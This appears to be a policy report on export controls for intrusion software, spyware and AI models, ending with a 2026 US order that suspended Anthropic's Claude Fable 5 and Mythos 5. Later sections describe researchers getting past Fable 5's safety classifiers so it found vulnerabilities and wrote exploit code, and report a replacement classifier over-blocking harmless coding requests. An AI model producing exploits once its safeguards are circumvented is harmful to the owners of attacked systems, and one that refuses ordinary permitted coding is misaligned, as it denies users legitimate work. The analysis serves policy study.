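Anderson and the five groups asked BIS to restore the exception for software on general sale. They argued that this would exempt researchers' tools but not spyware, which companies sell at high prices to a few government customers who need continuing support. If a testing product did not qualify, they said, BIS could issue broad permissions covering non-government buyers. The groups also wanted the control on technology for developing intrusion software to apply only to transfers made to governments or for military or police purposes.

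Privacy International proposed a more direct test, under which an exporter would need a licence only if it knew that a government might use the item to monitor devices for intelligence or law enforcement. The charity admitted that this would be hard to enforce, but pointed out that nearly all spyware makers sell openly and exclusively to governments. It also wanted BIS to list protected research activities in the rule itself, because answers on a website gave researchers too little legal certainty.

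These proposals resembled BIS's 2000 encryption rules, which freed most sales to private buyers but kept some controls on sales to governments. The proposals relied on the customer's identity and purpose to distinguish uses that looked the same in the software's behaviour. This was more practical for spyware than it would be for coding agents, because a spyware seller knows that its customer is a government and what that government wants to do, whereas a coding agent company sells the same product to web shops and AI labs.

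BIS did not adopt the narrower version. Ruohonen and Kimppa date the proposal's withdrawal to July 2015, the month comments closed. BIS says it decided not to amend the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate the text, which they changed in 2017 and the United States adopted in 2021. Until then, Europe had controls on intrusion software that the United States did not (Korzak, 2025, *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*).

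## How was the intrusion-software rule repaired, and did it restrain spyware?

In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the US Commerce Secretary, told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the 2013 control on intrusion software and would ask the other Wassenaar states to delete it. The other states kept it. American negotiators won only limited changes to the text, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). Those changes and the American rule that followed in 2021 left the disputed definition of intrusion software in place, but made the control depend more on who receives a tool or a piece of knowledge, and for what purpose.

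### The changes of 2016 and 2017

The Wassenaar states narrowed the entries on tools, which now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating and communicating with it. The new wording should exempt a laboratory system that only receives and records messages from captured malware, because the system communicates with the malware but does not command it. The entries still cover a spyware server that controls what a phone records. They also cover many penetration-testing products, because these direct the exploits they deliver, and Lichtenbaum and colleagues still counted such products among the control's targets.

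Accounts differ on when this happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the new wording among the changes of December 2017. Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) does the same and describes the 2016 talks as a failure for the United States. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting records that members had already amended the opening words of both entries, and slides in its *Changes Made to the Lists*, which cover the years to 2016, include the phrase "command and control". The 2016 talks therefore seem to have produced part of the repair, while the exemptions that researchers most wanted came a year later.

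The members added those exemptions as notes in December 2017. One exempts software designed only to provide updates or upgrades, if the owner or operator of the receiving system has authorised them and the update does not turn the receiving software into intrusion software or a platform for controlling it. This solved the problem of automatic updaters and made the owner's consent part of the control for the first time.

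The other main exemption covers technical knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, with the aim of resolving it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it.

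Under the exemption, the Boston researcher could privately send the German company a full explanation of how to exploit the flaw she had found. If she sold the same explanation to a spyware maker, the exemption would not apply, because a spyware maker is not responsible for fixing the flaw. The drafters now distinguished the two cases by the recipient's job and the reason for the exchange, instead of by the technology.

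Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised during the negotiations, explained the need for this change in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. She wrote that export paperwork under the old text could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. Defenders in several countries have to share what they learn while such an attack is still spreading.

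The exemption covers only the entries on technology, so a controlled program that one defender sends another remains controlled. Hinck also noted that it was unclear how the changes would help makers of legitimate security tools whose work was neither disclosure nor incident response. Another note lets governments ask for information to check that people are using the exemption properly.

### The American exception, step by step

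The United States adopted the amended control in an October 2021 rule that took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The rule added the intrusion tools and network surveillance systems to the control list but created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that allows most trade in them without a licence. The new entry was somewhat narrower than the broad one BIS had proposed in 2015, which had almost no exceptions.

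An exporter first checks whether the rule covers the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that published material is still exempt and so are unpublished exploits, although a military exploit may fall under the munitions rules. Testing software that contains certain encryption or code-breaking functions stays under the encryption entries, and their exceptions apply.

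For a controlled cybersecurity item, the exporter checks the destination and the recipient. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D, which includes China, covers countries that raise concerns such as national security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo. The table shows how the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, applies to a company that wants to export a controlled penetration-testing tool.

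| Recipient | Can the company use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Iran or Cuba | No |
| A government body in a country outside Group D | Yes |
| A private company in a country outside Group D | Yes |
| A government body in China | No |
| A bank, insurer, hospital or subsidiary of an American company in China | Yes |
| Any other private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |

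Narrow exceptions cover national incident-response teams and some police work in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, Group D countries that the United States otherwise treats more favourably than the rest of the group.

The rule's definition of "government" includes people acting on a government's behalf, as well as telephone companies, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. A bank or hospital on the favoured list does not count as a government body, even if the state owns it. BIS clarified this overlap in May 2022 after exporters complained that the two categories were unclear, as Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* explains.

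The last step applies to every recipient. A company may not use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. A tester has that permission by contract, but police secretly recording a suspect do not, even with a warrant. On this wording, a company selling spyware would generally need a licence, whatever the country.

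BIS worried that exporters would avoid this condition by adding encryption to their products and using the encryption exception. In May 2022 it added the same condition to that exception for products that combine the two functions.

ACE resolves some of the cases that critics raised in 2015. An American company can send its testing software to a foreign subsidiary without a licence, unless the subsidiary is in one of the most restricted destinations. A professor can usually explain an unpublished attack technique to a Chinese doctoral student in the United States, because the limit on private recipients in China does not apply to deemed exports. The professor would still need a licence if the student were acting for a government that ACE excludes.

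The Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the rule would lead to only 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. This estimate allows about half an hour per form at $30 an hour. It leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply, which was a large part of the complaint in 2015. Hewlett-Packard's experience with the Tokyo hacking contest had shown how expensive that work can be. ACE requires no application, but an exporter still has to classify the item, identify the recipient and consider how the recipient will use it.

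The condition about permission is the most useful part of the repair because it distinguishes a hired tester from a spy, who breaks into a computer without the victim's consent. It would not transfer easily to automated AI research, because an AI company that runs experiments on its own machines has authorized them itself. Any harm would come from what the research produced, and checking for consent would not identify that harm in advance.

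### Europe's catch-all for surveillance tools

The European Union began applying the list control in 2015. Article 5 of its 2021 Dual-use Regulation also lets governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if they may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. For listed products, licensing authorities should give particular weight to the same risks, according to the regulation's preamble (European Union (2021)).

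The requirement can arise in two ways, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A licensing authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Otherwise, if the exporter's own checks show that a customer intends a prohibited use, the exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether the sale can go ahead.

The product must still be a "cyber-surveillance item", meaning one specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines interpret "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the person being watched could not objectively expect it.

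These tests leave it unclear whether some important products are covered. The guidelines suggest that facial recognition software for analysing stored video could be. But much of that video comes from cameras in plain view, and SIPRI could not see how such a system would count as covert. Tools for inspecting internet traffic are also hard to classify, because a company can sell one as a network security product and the buyer can build it into a surveillance system.

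The European knowledge test is also more lenient towards exporters than the American one. Under the guidelines, a European exporter is "aware" of misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, while an American exporter loses the exception if it has reason to know. A European company that asks few questions might therefore avoid the duty to notify, although under the regulation it is supposed to investigate its customers. The final guidelines included no worked examples of sales that would need a licence, even though companies had asked for them.

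By October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect, governments and exporters had made only limited use of the catch-all. SIPRI thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand how to apply it. Or there may have been few unlisted products worth stopping, though SIPRI named several that might qualify, including services that trick mobile networks into revealing a person's location.

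SIPRI also described the surveillance products on the European list as "single-use", meaning that their makers design them for police and intelligence agencies. This description is slightly too broad, because the entries on intrusion tools can also cover commercial testing products, but it helps explain why most of these controls are workable. Governments have been unwilling to list surveillance tools with large civilian markets because they fear disrupting legitimate security work, and coding agents have a larger civilian market than any of those tools.

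### What the licence figures show

European governments now publish some results. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives figures for all cyber-surveillance items, of which spyware is a small part.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of these decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

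Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring software and only 18 for intrusion software, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper.

Governments therefore approved nearly all the sales that companies asked them about. This does not prove that the control was weak, because companies that expected a refusal may never have applied, and the approved customers may have posed little risk. The small number of applications for intrusion software also does not show that the spyware trade had shrunk, because one licence can cover many sales, and companies can move their sales offices outside the EU or ignore the rule.

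### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Listing intrusion software gave the Italian government a way to restrict exports by the spyware company Hacking Team. In 2015 the government eased the company's worries about the new controls by giving it a global licence, which allowed it to sell to many countries without separate approvals. The government revoked that licence in spring 2016, and the company then needed permission for each sale outside the EU.

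Italy granted Hacking Team's licence and later revoked it, though the control's wording had not changed. Between the two decisions, a leak of the company's documents exposed its customers and embarrassed the government. The control gave officials the power to restrain Hacking Team, but publicity probably had more to do with their decision to use that power.

FinFisher, a German group, made spyware that researchers had linked to several repressive governments. In May 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers, alleging that they had supplied the software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence, under a contract from early 2015. Prosecutors could bring the charges only because the EU had put this kind of software on its control list.

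The control also worked slowly in this case. Prosecutors brought charges eight years after the contract, too late to prevent the alleged sale, and FinFisher had already become insolvent in 2022. The prospect of a criminal trial may still have made other European companies more careful.

### Naming the company instead

These controls largely did not reach NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, because Israel is not a Wassenaar member. Israel generally copies the Wassenaar lists into its own law, but Korzak notes that its controls on intrusion software are looser than the 2013 text. Export controls also do not stop a government from buying spyware from abroad. The EU restricted spyware exports, but in 2021 a group of news organisations reported that several EU governments had used Pegasus, and in 2023 a European Parliament committee found that some of that use had broken EU law.

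In November 2021 the US Commerce Department tried another tool, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. It added NSO and Candiru, a second Israeli spyware company, after concluding that both had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials.

The intrusion-software entries restrict what a spyware maker may sell, so they depend on the government of the country where the maker is based. The Entity List restricts what a listed company may buy from the United States, such as computers and software, so Washington did not need Israel's cooperation. Officials also did not have to define spyware in a way that spared security researchers, because they only had to name two companies.

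The listing also served as a warning to investors and customers, although it did not itself forbid anyone to buy from NSO. In 2022 L3Harris, an American defence contractor, ended talks about acquiring NSO's technology after the White House raised concerns. That suggests the listing, or the policy behind it, had a commercial effect, but the effect is hard to separate from that of two lawsuits against NSO, one filed by WhatsApp in 2019 and the other by Apple in the same month as the listing. The United States later added financial sanctions on other spyware companies and visa restrictions on people in the trade.

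Naming a company has its own weaknesses. Officials do it only after they have found evidence of harm, and it covers only the company named. Candiru had already traded under several other names, so officials had to list those too. NSO stayed in business after it was listed, and confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had bought control of it. The list controls can apply to a company that nobody has heard of, if its government enforces them. Naming can restrict a notorious company even when its own government does not enforce those controls.

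### Korzak's three lessons

Korzak draws three lessons from the Wassenaar controls: governments now have to weigh cybersecurity and human rights as well as trade and national security, the controls have proved contentious, and their effectiveness is inherently limited.

The repairs support the point about competing interests, but also show that governments can deal with some of those interests separately. The 2017 exemptions protected security research by identifying the people who fix flaws, without making it easier to sell spyware to a secret police force. Europe's catch-all addressed human rights by basing controls on how the customer would use the product. The hardest conflicts remain where the same customer, such as a police force, may have both good and bad uses for a product.

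States adopted the two 2013 controls at the same meeting, using the same kind of instrument, but only the more loosely defined one met strong opposition. This suggests that the loose definition caused more of the opposition than the decision to use export controls did, although security companies also objected to licensing delays that any workable definition would have brought.

The lesson that export controls have limits has the strongest support. NSO operated from outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Hacking Team's licence shows that a single government can apply the same text in opposite ways within a year. The control list is also becoming harder to update. Russia is a member and can block any change, and SIPRI thought political divisions made a new entry for phone-tracking tools unlikely soon. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's own list when delays in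 the international bodies had kept them off the common lists. Kim (2021) had already found that the United States, the EU and China were moving away from Wassenaar's approach to surveillance technology, and from one another's.

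## What happened when export controls reached AI software and AI models?

Between 2020 and 2026 the United States applied export controls to two kinds of AI-related software, then to trained AI models, and finally to people's use of two commercial models over the internet. Only the control on chip-design software began as an agreement among the Wassenaar states. The United States wrote the others alone and used a different property to define what each one covered.

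| Date | What needed a licence | What the line depended on |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Software that trains AI to find objects in satellite images | Four functions in a product made for that job |
| August 2022 | Software for designing the most advanced chips | The type of transistor in the chip |
| January 2025 | The weights of large AI models | The amount of computing used in training |
| May 2025 | Chip-design software more generally | Whether the customer was in China |
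| 12 June 2026 | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The model's name and the user's nationality |
| 26 June 2026 | The same, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | Whether the customer was on an approved list |

### Satellite images and a list of functions

On 6 January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence, for every destination except Canada, to export a narrow kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The rule covered a product only if its makers had "specially designed" it to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, on such images, and if it performed four steps. To find trucks, for example, the software would first let an analyst mark some trucks on the screen, along with some things that are not trucks. It would then adjust the size, colour and angle of the truck examples so that they looked alike, train the network on all the examples, and use the trained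 network to look for trucks in new images.

Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, complained in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that the rule set no numerical limits. He preferred rules like those for chips, which can allow one size of circuit and forbid a smaller one. He pointed out that almost every machine learning project has an interface, adjusts its data and trains a network, so only the fourth step was distinctive. The same code could sort medical scans or images from a game without a licence. He concluded that the more widely useful a technology is, the less a government achieves by controlling one use of it.

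Aitel was right that the rule left most of the technology unrestricted, but its narrow scope also kept it from disrupting ordinary work. The rule covered only products that performed every listed function, like the 2013 French control on internet surveillance systems, which few companies opposed. But a seller could avoid the rule by leaving out one function. A customer could also take a general image-recognition program, which the rule did not cover, and train it on photographs of trucks. The rule restricted a convenient finished product but not the parts from which a skilled customer could build one.

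### Chip design, first by transistor and then by country

In August 2022 BIS announced a control on software specially designed for developing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. A transistor is a tiny switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In the newest chips the gate surrounds the current's path on all sides, which wastes less power. The control applied only if the software also turned a description of the chip's logic into a layout that a factory can use, or optimised the chip's power use or timing.

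This line depended on a physical feature of the chip being designed. Engineers choose a factory's manufacturing process before they lay out a chip, so they already know which type of transistor it will have. The software was harder to classify because the same programs can also design chips with older transistors. BIS asked companies which software features were particularly useful for designing chips with the new type.

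An AI rule could copy this approach by covering software for developing models with a stated property. But if that property were greater capability, researchers often wouldn't know until after an experiment whether the rule covered their work.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department went much further without changing the published entry. It sent letters telling the three leading makers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to supply customers in China, even for software unrelated to the new transistors. The companies announced in early July that Commerce had withdrawn the requirement, as the United States and China eased a wider trade dispute.

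An "is-informed" letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department to one company that it needs a licence for stated transactions. The department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader control. Officials also avoid most of the work of defining what is controlled, because they can name the company, the product and the destination in the letter.

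### Model weights and an amount of computing

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion useful operations a second, would need almost four months to reach that total.

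This limit was the nearest AI equivalent of the old limits on key length. A developer could calculate from its own records how much computing it had used to train a model. But that amount didn't measure the model's ability. A better training algorithm can produce an equally able model with less computing, so strong models could have stayed under the limit as algorithms improved. More companies with no dangerous product could also have crossed it as computing became cheaper.

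The control did not apply to weights that a developer had published. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a model cannot be contained once anyone can download it. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone, much as the rules treat published encryption source code.

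Nobody found out how well the threshold worked. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said it would replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, so the many accounts that describe the rule as rescinded that month are imprecise. In June 2026, Reddie still described the entry on weights as unenforced rather than repealed.

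A control on weights could not have separated a coding agent from an automated AI researcher, even if BIS had enforced it, because both can run on the same weights. It also would not have affected a company that kept its weights in the United States and sold access to the model online, which is how most businesses buy the strongest models.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The model was very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Defenders need to find flaws so that they can repair their systems, but attackers want to find and exploit them. Anthropic therefore sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

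The public version relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set them. They were supposed to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks. They also blocked ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic added a "safety margin" by also blocking requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

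Anthropic was trying to keep selling a general coding agent while withholding its use for cybersecurity, and some legislators want the same kind of separation for AI research. It decided what the public could do with the agent based on the content of each request, and what its partners could do based on who they were.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the first line and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the requests were routine defensive work and fell within or close to the safety margin. The administration took the matter much more seriously.

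### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

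Lutnick relied on two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the EAR, that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

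The second ground fitted the order poorly. The section concerns particular countries and a particular kind of user, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadian or British customers with no connection to any intelligence service. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the section that way.

On the first ground, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what "principled distinctions" the department was drawing between advanced models (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

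Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licence applications. His answer covered letters in general but did not address the conditions attached to the emerging-technology power, which the four members had asked about.

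The rule was simple. It covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it required a licence for anyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, regardless of what they were doing with the model. A Canadian programmer using one of these models to fix a form for a law firm needed a licence, while an American criminal using one to look for a way into a bank did not.

### Why Americans lost access too

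Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that evening because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

More time might not have solved the problem. Many people never log in to Anthropic's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they use a program in which another company has embedded the model, or an agent that sends requests on its own. Suppose an Ohio manufacturer buys a code-review tool that sends each programmer's work to Fable 5. Anthropic sees requests from the toolmaker's account. The toolmaker may know only that the manufacturer pays the bill, and the manufacturer may not know the citizenship of a contractor's staff. All three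 companies would need records they previously had no reason to keep.

Users of Fable 5 had no equivalent of the certificates that identified banks to exported browsers in the 1990s. The letter's wording already covered many harmless people, and because there was no way to apply it only to the people it covered, the ban extended to everyone else.

The safety order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, an allied government body that was evaluating the models' safety at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

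### The trusted partners came back first

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

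So the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. This makes sense if officials trusted the selected customers more than they trusted the classifiers. The annex also solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic could check whether an organisation was on a list, and approved organisations could give access to their foreign staff. But the method works only for a limited group, since officials could not have vetted hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users one by one. General access therefore depended on the safeguards.

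Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations.

The new safeguard made the public product worse at ordinary coding work. Anthropic said that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but it did not publish how often, so nobody outside the company can weigh the harm against the benefit. This is still direct evidence of over-capture in a commercial coding agent. It happened because a request to find and fix a fault can look much the same whether or not the fault is a security risk.

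According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June committed Anthropic to looking for and dealing with security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing models, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal. The episode showed other developers that Commerce might act after a safeguard failed, but not how serious the failure had to be.

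Anthropic began drafting a more graduated test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If regulators adopted a similar test, they could require repairs for minor failures and shutdowns only for severe ones. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States had no trusted process for choosing proportionate remedies.

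### How strong was the security case?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented the administration's argument that a credible partner had shown officials how to obtain something close to a cyber weapon from a product on general sale. Officials asked Anthropic to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, the company refused, and export controls were the last resort. Officials may also have worried that China could copy the model, a concern reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The copying would be done by distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers to a great many questions.

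There was a sound general reason to act quickly. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. If a simple trick had given everybody that ability, waiting for a published rule could have left power companies and banks exposed for months. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, also argued that a powerful dual-use model is the sort of thing export-control laws exist to govern.

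The public evidence about this particular bypass is much weaker. Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A researcher who had reviewed the findings, quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, said the questions were ones "normal defenders would ask AI".

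Anthropic had an interest in the result of its own tests, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. When members of Congress asked Kessler who in the department assessed such risks, he named the same centre. He insisted that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the model and not on a phone call from Amazon. The government has not published that evaluation, which may contain something worse than the results Anthropic saw.

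Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that a government could apply to a model. Under an incremental test, the government considers whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability test, it considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer sees a serious argument for each. The argument for the incremental test is that controlling what everybody can already get costs American firms business for little gain. The argument for the capability test is that a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act after the ability has spread.

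On the published evidence, neither test would have led to the restrictions Commerce imposed. Under the incremental test, results that Haiku 4.5 could match would not justify a worldwide ban. Under the capability test, Commerce should also have restricted the other models that produced the same results, but it left them on sale. The order is easier to explain if officials feared that the bypass would soon lead to a much wider one, exposing abilities that only this model had. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June, but conceded that somebody probably would eventually.

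Some observers suspected that the export order had another motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. This is reason to doubt that officials chose the company on purely technical grounds, but it does not prove that their security concern was insincere. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, so officials' concern extended beyond Anthropic.

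### Does history show that such controls fail?

Critics see the June order as the latest in a series of failed export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denying technology to rivals pushes them to build their own. They say that restrictions on AI chips led Chinese laboratories to develop cheaper models and give them away. They also say that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

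They found signs of the same reaction in June. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anybody could download, and promoted it as free from borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model the following day, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as carrying no risk of export controls.

Z.ai cannot have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order did not cause its development, though it gave the company something to advertise. The announcements do not show how many customers switched, and an 18-day interruption was too short to reveal much about where businesses will buy AI in future. The rise on OpenRouter began long before June 2026 and could be due as much to low prices as to export controls.

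Hosting also makes the comparison with cryptography less exact. Once PGP was on the internet, no order to its author could retrieve the copies, but Fable 5 stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in an evening. The June order worked in the narrow sense that it stopped people from using a named model.

The critics have a stronger case about what that achieved. If weaker models could produce the same results, losing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers but did a great deal of harm to defenders and ordinary customers. Foreign governments also learned that an American service could disappear without warning, and Graylin and Rosenwasser expect this to make downloadable models more attractive. That is plausible, since a foreign company that has downloaded a model no longer depends on Washington's permission, but the evidence so far is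 mostly sellers' advertising.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, is less willing to take either side. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment among the cases in which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. But he also thinks that selling freely ensures that rivals get the technology, and that this matters more now that China is close behind. He doubts technical fixes too, because none is permanent. He concludes that the United States should concentrate on developing technology faster, which doesn't help a legislator who worries that AI is developing too fast.

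### Was using the model an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to an American AI company, the model runs on the company's computers and only the answer crosses the border, not the weights or source code. BIS had treated such hosted software as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

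The position was similar for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. But the letter assumed that giving a foreigner access to the model was a release.

Rozenshtein suggests three things that the government might be controlling, and they lead to very different rules.

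Model weights fit export law best because they are a file that somebody can copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people it needed to repair the safeguards.

The second is the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so if Fable 5 explained to a foreign customer how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be an export. This theory has a firmer basis in the text of the regulations, but it would justify a licence only for dangerous answers and could not easily support a ban on harmless uses such as translation. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not identify which hacking tools or other listed goods their answers would help anyone develop.

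The third is access itself, which the letter claimed to control. The government could defend this by pointing to distillation. If a rival can build an imitation from enough of a model's answers, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that engineers can also recover source code from object code with enough effort, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. That is a good answer for foreigners in the United States, but it is less complete for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. The government's difficulty with foreigners abroad is more basic, since the model stays in the United States when they use it.

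The effect of a rule on automated AI research would depend on whether it required a licence for model weights, answers or access. A licence for weights would not cover a foreign company that uses an American coding agent to run its experiments. A licence for answers would require somebody to decide which answers advance AI. A licence for access could stop the foreign company, but it would also stop hospitals and web shops unless it included a further test of who the users were or what they were doing.

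### A lawsuit, a bill and a rule about chips

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. The company asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's legal powers and that the models were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Commerce withdrew the order a week later but reserved the right to impose it again, so the withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to issue it.

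Congress had already considered granting that power expressly. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach hosted services. That is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, officials would still need to show that a particular model was a controlled item.

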